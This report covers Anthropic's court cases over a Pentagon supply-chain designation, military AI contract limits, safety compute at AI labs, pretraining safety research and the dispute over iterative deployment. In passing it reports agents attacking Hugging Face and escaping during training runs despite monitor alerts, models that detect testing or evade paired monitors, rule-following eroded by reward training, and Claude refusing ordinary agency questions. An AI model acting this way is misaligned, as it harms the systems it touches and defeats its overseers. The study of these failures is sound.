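The Pentagon had used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10, a 2010 procurement power | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
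| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair process. The Pentagon wrote its four-page justification after Hegseth had announced the decision. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the justification emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also kept discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

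The appeals court in Washington had been more deferential from the start. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

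In September the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic could not alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could still constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents the majority relied on: Claude had refused some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

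Both incidents look weaker as evidence in the California record. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, the objection was a remark that an unnamed executive made to a contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

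The September ruling could also affect labs other than Anthropic. If a model's training can make its developer a supply chain risk, even without bad intent, a lab could lose military work over safeguards built into the model as well as over limits in a contract.

The California injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and the designation under the older law, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain under the 2018 act. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department had almost finished replacing Claude for classified work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No decision was public by early December.

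### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, but announced its own classified agreement on 27 February 2026, hours after the government broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful" uses but says its contracts also set limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes three of these limits from a statement OpenAI published in July: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no "high-stakes automated decisions".

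These limits sound at least as strict as Anthropic's, but the contract extract that OpenAI published in February was narrower. It barred the models from independently directing weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they then stood, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. Even so, a limit that repeats existing rules forbids nothing new. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though as Anthropic's chief executive he was not a neutral judge.

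Protest achieved more at OpenAI than at Google. Some staff objected to OpenAI's Pentagon deal, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman admitted the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and reopened parts of it. OpenAI then added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance. Cancelled subscriptions can hurt a company quickly, and the Pentagon had little reason to refuse because OpenAI was asking to clarify a deal it had already signed. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

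The limits fared differently depending on where each company had put them:

| | Public principle | Usage policy | Contract with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Weapons and surveillance pledge removed in 2025 | Government can request changes to safety filters | Advisory wording only; no veto |
| OpenAI | New limits published in July 2026, after the deal | General military ban removed in 2024 | Some limits, partly tied to existing law |
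| Anthropic | Two limits defended in public | Two limits kept, most others offered up | Pentagon rejected the limits and ended the relationship |

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they applied only to Anthropic. The Pentagon could buy models from companies that accepted its terms, so Anthropic's refusal probably did little to change what the military could do with AI.

### Who can check on a classified network

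None of these limits is easy to verify. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, and the Pentagon has obvious reasons not to show a supplier its operations. Anthropic told the California court that it could not see the military's prompts, change an installed model or shut it down. The military version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Google is in much the same position with Gemini.

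OpenAI said in February that it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances. These measures could help it notice a prohibited use. But the cleared staff could not tell the public what they had seen, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to confront a major customer.

That leaves the government mostly overseeing itself, through the Pentagon's lawyers and inspector general and congressional committees with access to classified information. A contract could also appoint an independent auditor with the necessary security clearance, but none of the three labs is known to have obtained one.

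A contract term can still be useful without outside verification. Military lawyers must consider it when they advise on an operation, and an official who sees a breach can point to it in a complaint. With Google's "should not" wording, the official has much less to cite.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon has a case against company limits even if it intends nothing sinister. Voters choose the president and Congress and can remove them, but they have no such power over Amodei, who leads Anthropic. If each supplier added its own moral rules, commanders would have to remember which model they could use for what, and might find out in the middle of an operation that a company read a clause differently. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions, which a military would understandably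 find unacceptable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the law already sets the limits, and Anthropic was asking for the power to interpret them.

Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. They disagreed over whether a company may decline to sell its product for certain uses. Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. As long as the Pentagon has that choice, a lab's refusal to sell isn't a veto over what the military does, though it would come much closer to one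 if no rival could match the lab's model.

The argument from democracy is also weaker where the law has gaps. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance in practice. "All lawful uses" would permit this, although Congress has never specifically voted to allow surveillance on that scale. A developer may also know better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes, which is a reason to listen to its warnings about autonomous weapons even if elected officials make the final decision.

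OpenAI wrote in July that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Such a law could apply to the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from.

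## Does working on safety from the start change the result?

Anthropic gave up a major military customer to keep two of its limits, and linked that decision to its founding purpose. If a founding purpose can influence a lab in this way, labs founded with a safety mission should act differently from other labs when safety becomes expensive. Researchers can't rerun a lab's founding to test this, but they can train similar models, adding safeguards early in some and late in others, and compare the results.

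### Labs with a safety mission

Four labs made safety or public benefit central when they announced themselves:

| Lab | What its founders said | What it has done since |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Non-profit research to benefit humanity, free of any need for financial return | Sells ChatGPT and other products through a commercial company |
| Anthropic (2021) | Research on reliable, interpretable and steerable AI, with commercial uses later | Sells Claude; filed for a stock market listing in 2026 |
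| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | One goal and one product, a safe superintelligence | Had released no product by late 2025 |
| LawZero (2025) | Non-profit research on AI that explains and predicts but does not act on its own | Leaves AI agents out of its research plan |

OpenAI's founders argued that a lab without investors could focus on a good outcome for people. By 2019 they had decided that a non-profit could not raise enough money for the computing power they wanted, and set up a company that could take investment.

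Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, had a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. It explained that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's founding purpose delayed its product, and the delay probably helped OpenAI become the better-known company.

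Anthropic now shows less sign of such restraint. It told investors in its prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. By then the company had dropped its promise to pause.

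Anthropic has long argued that a lab has to work with the most capable models to learn how to make them safe, and that it needs revenue to pay for them. That may be right, but by this argument almost any successful product serves the mission, so it is hard to judge the company's decisions against its founding purpose.

The two younger labs tried to avoid this pressure. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence and promised that short-term commercial pressure would not affect its work, although he also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, so it will presumably have to sell a product eventually. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded with about $30 million from donors, has no investors to satisfy. As of late 2025, both labs had stayed close to their founding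 plans, but neither had been forced to choose between its mission and a large existing business.

Companies can also develop good safety practices without a founding safety mission. In Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, Google and Microsoft came close behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much computing power goes to safety

How a lab divides its computing power is a useful measure of its priorities because computing power is scarce. Giving more to a safety team usually means taking it from people who want to build a better product.

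In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it did not cover computing power secured later. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, for example, the same amount would be only 2% of it.

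Press reports in May 2024 said OpenAI had never given the team the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Fortune (2024) later named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

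In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety, Hindustan Times reports. That week may be unrepresentative, especially if a large training run was under way. The figure also leaves out the computing used to serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%.

The share of computing a lab reports spending on safety also depends on what it counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so it could be counted as safety or product work. Monitoring takes a lot of extra computing, so a lab that counted it as safety would report a much larger share. Some valuable safety research needs many skilled people but little computing, so it would add little to the share.

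Even with these limits, 6% is low for a company that has warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic gives no figure for safety spending in its prospectus, and says it has to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. If Anthropic regularly published a figure based on the same definition, readers could see whether safety's share was growing.

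### Where safety can enter a model

Before training, developers can remove dangerous text from the data or rewrite it. During pre-training, they can add examples of good behaviour or tags that mark harmful passages. Afterwards, they can teach the model to refuse certain requests, try to suppress particular knowledge, and add filters to the finished product.

One reason to start early is that later training often changes how a model uses what it has learned without removing it. Starting early also avoids the problem ethics teams had when colleagues consulted them just before a launch. But early choices are expensive to correct. A developer can quickly fix a mistake in a filter around a product, while a mistake in the pre-training data may mean training the model again.

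### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could be kept from ever learning about biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest version removed all of them, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models' general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

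At first, the filtered models did about as well as models with the best late safeguards, which suppress the same knowledge after training. But further training on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to make the late safeguards fail, while it had no such effect on the filtered models. When the researchers deliberately tried to teach the missing subject, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as the late safeguards did. This resistance is especially useful for models that anyone can download and modify.

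The filter did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it. A safeguard added later helped with this, which is a good reason to use both. The tests also used harmless questions related to dangerous biology, so they measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Scores in biology and other subjects held up, although a real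 lab would have to decide which biology is too dangerous to teach.

### Teaching a model how to behave

Filtering does less to change a model's willingness to help with something harmful. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared models with 1.7 billion parameters that had learned from different mixtures of web text. (One of the researchers was Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.) After pre-training, every model learned to refuse harmful requests, and nearly all attempts to get harmful answers then failed. The researchers next trained the models on ordinary maths problems and tried again:

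| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus riskier text rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| All of that, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| All of that, plus lessons on why the behaviour is harmful | 20.0% |
| All of that, plus tags on harmful text and a check for the tags during use | 8.4% |

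Without the maths training, the late safety training would have looked sufficient for all the models. Keeping only the safest text made things worse, probably because the model had never seen what it was supposed to refuse. The tags worked much better when the researchers used them in pre-training (about 8%) than when they added them only afterwards (about 30%). But the best result also needed a check while the model was answering, so early data doesn't fully explain it.

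O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for them and not here because a specific scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove it. A tendency to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. Removing knowledge doesn't necessarily make refusals harder to teach, though. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did.

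Developers can also add stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues generated millions of documents in which an AI faces a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and makes the right choice. These documents formed about 1% of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. On two-choice questions about such situations, the model's share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

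Most of this effect remained after later training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The extra documents lowered scores on general tests by two to four points. They also didn't fix a known problem in which training on one narrow kind of unsafe behaviour makes a model worse in many other ways.

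### Is the earliest start the best?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) got conflicting results when they varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They introduced the material from *Safety Pretraining* at the beginning of pre-training, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Until then, each model saw only safe text. Starting at 20% or 60% generally produced the safest models in normal use, but starting at the beginning was best with the check for harmful tags. The models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer.

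Tice and colleagues found that adding the stories late in training gave most of the benefit. Models trained on the stories throughout still chose badly 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models that got them only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth of the material. A lab could therefore improve an existing model without starting again.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found much stronger evidence for starting early. They attached short comments, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of the training documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pre-training, and another on the same comments only near the end. On unfamiliar dilemmas about AI risk, the early comments led to safer choices, while the late ones brought no improvement. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage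 points in the smaller experiment and 19 in the larger. But late comments were as good or better at helping a model resist attempts to trick it.

The type of material may explain part of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' stories closely resembled their test questions, so a model could learn the pattern late in training. Minder and colleagues' comments were mostly about ordinary web pages, and the model had to apply the same values to different situations. That is closer to what a lab would need, since it can't write a story for every situation an agent will meet. But two sizes of model are weak evidence for a trend, and the larger had only 3 billion parameters.

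### What later training can undo

Even when safety work starts early, a good deal still depends on later training, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports encouraging results for an early start. It compares a model that learned to comment on safety in both pre-training and post-training with one that learned to do so only in post-training. The early start raised the share of unsafe answers the model recognised from about 80% to 91%, with slightly more false alarms. Further training quickly erased the habit in the model that learned it only in post-training, but had less effect on the model that learned it early.

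*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result with models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers invented a shipping business in which a model had to choose ships either by a charter of seven rules or by profit. One model read 190 million tokens about the charter after its main pre-training, then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

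The researchers then changed 164 of those examples, just 2%, so that they favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still recite the rules and ranked them above profit. This is much like decoupling in a company, where the formal policy remains in place but staff do what they are rewarded for.

Models also did poorly at applying rules that appeared in the charter documents but not in the later examples. One model applied them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. Baines and colleagues caution that the labs' own methods may be better. They also introduced the charter after the main pre-training, so they did not test whether the effects of a much earlier start would have lasted.

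The finding matters for real agents because labs now do so much training with rewards. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings. Better pre-training data might have made the agents more cautious, but these later rewards could have cancelled the benefit. None of these experiments tested models on long tasks with real tools, where such failures occur.

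It is also unclear how much the labs use early safety measures. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers said they filtered harmful text from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI handles unforeseen failures differently, by releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. It calls this iterative deployment.

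OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump and held back GPT-2 partly for that reason. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's later view that AI improves through a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next one. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt and reveal kinds of misuse that laboratory tests might miss.

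OpenAI describes one case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A few staff had been using a model that could work on a task for a long time, and it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited use. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the day before it admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

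Sutskever has moved somewhat towards OpenAI's view. He founded Safe Superintelligence to reach its goal without releasing products along the way, but said in a November 2025 interview that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

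Robinson compared frontier labs to nuclear power plants and busy airports, where careful planning and several layers of protection keep an ordinary mistake from becoming a disaster. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wanted labs to look beyond specific rules and laws to their culture. This is a serious criticism of how much a safety framework can do, because he helped write OpenAI's rules.

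OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the second part of that reply. But its training pauses in July and September both came after agents had escaped, the pattern Robinson complained about.

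But his main example, the Hugging Face attack, happened during internal tests, so slower public releases would not have prevented it. It is better evidence against a habit of running an experiment first and repairing the defences afterwards than against iterative deployment.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The need for defence is a reason to give defenders good models quickly, but it doesn't require a lab to test dangerous agents behind weak barriers.

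### Nuclear plants and aircraft

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly through trial and error. Investigators learned about metal fatigue from the crashes of the Comet airliner in 1954, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to better training for reactor operators. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* also says that these industries learned from disasters that killed thousands of people. OpenAI could fairly say that iterative deployment works the same way.

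However, after each of those accidents, the rest of the world could still investigate and change the design. Robinson's concern is an irreversible loss of control over AI, which might leave no chance to do either. Whether trial and error is acceptable therefore depends on how bad the next error could be. It is much more reasonable for improving a chatbot that gives poor answers than for finding out whether a swarm of agents can escape.

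Not all engineering methods transfer to AI. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a pipe will bear, but nobody can reliably predict from a model's parameters how it will behave in a new situation. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic told investors that this possibility significantly limits its ability to assess its models' safety, Hindustan Times reports. Backup systems help most when they fail for different reasons, but two AI monitors with similar training may miss the same thing, and a capable agent may look for what they both miss. Labs also replace their models within months, while aircraft designs stay in service for decades.

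Robinson seems to accept part of this, since he also called for "new science" to keep autonomous systems under control. Until that science exists, a lab can't certify a model the way a regulator certifies an aircraft.

A lab can still build better barriers around the model, which requires much less understanding of what happens inside it. In many reactors, magnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut lets the rods fall and stops the reaction. A lab could design a training run on the same principle, so that it halts whenever its monitors stop sending an all-clear signal. In OpenAI's run of 20 September, the monitors raised an alert but the automatic stop failed. Such a design might have ended that run sooner.
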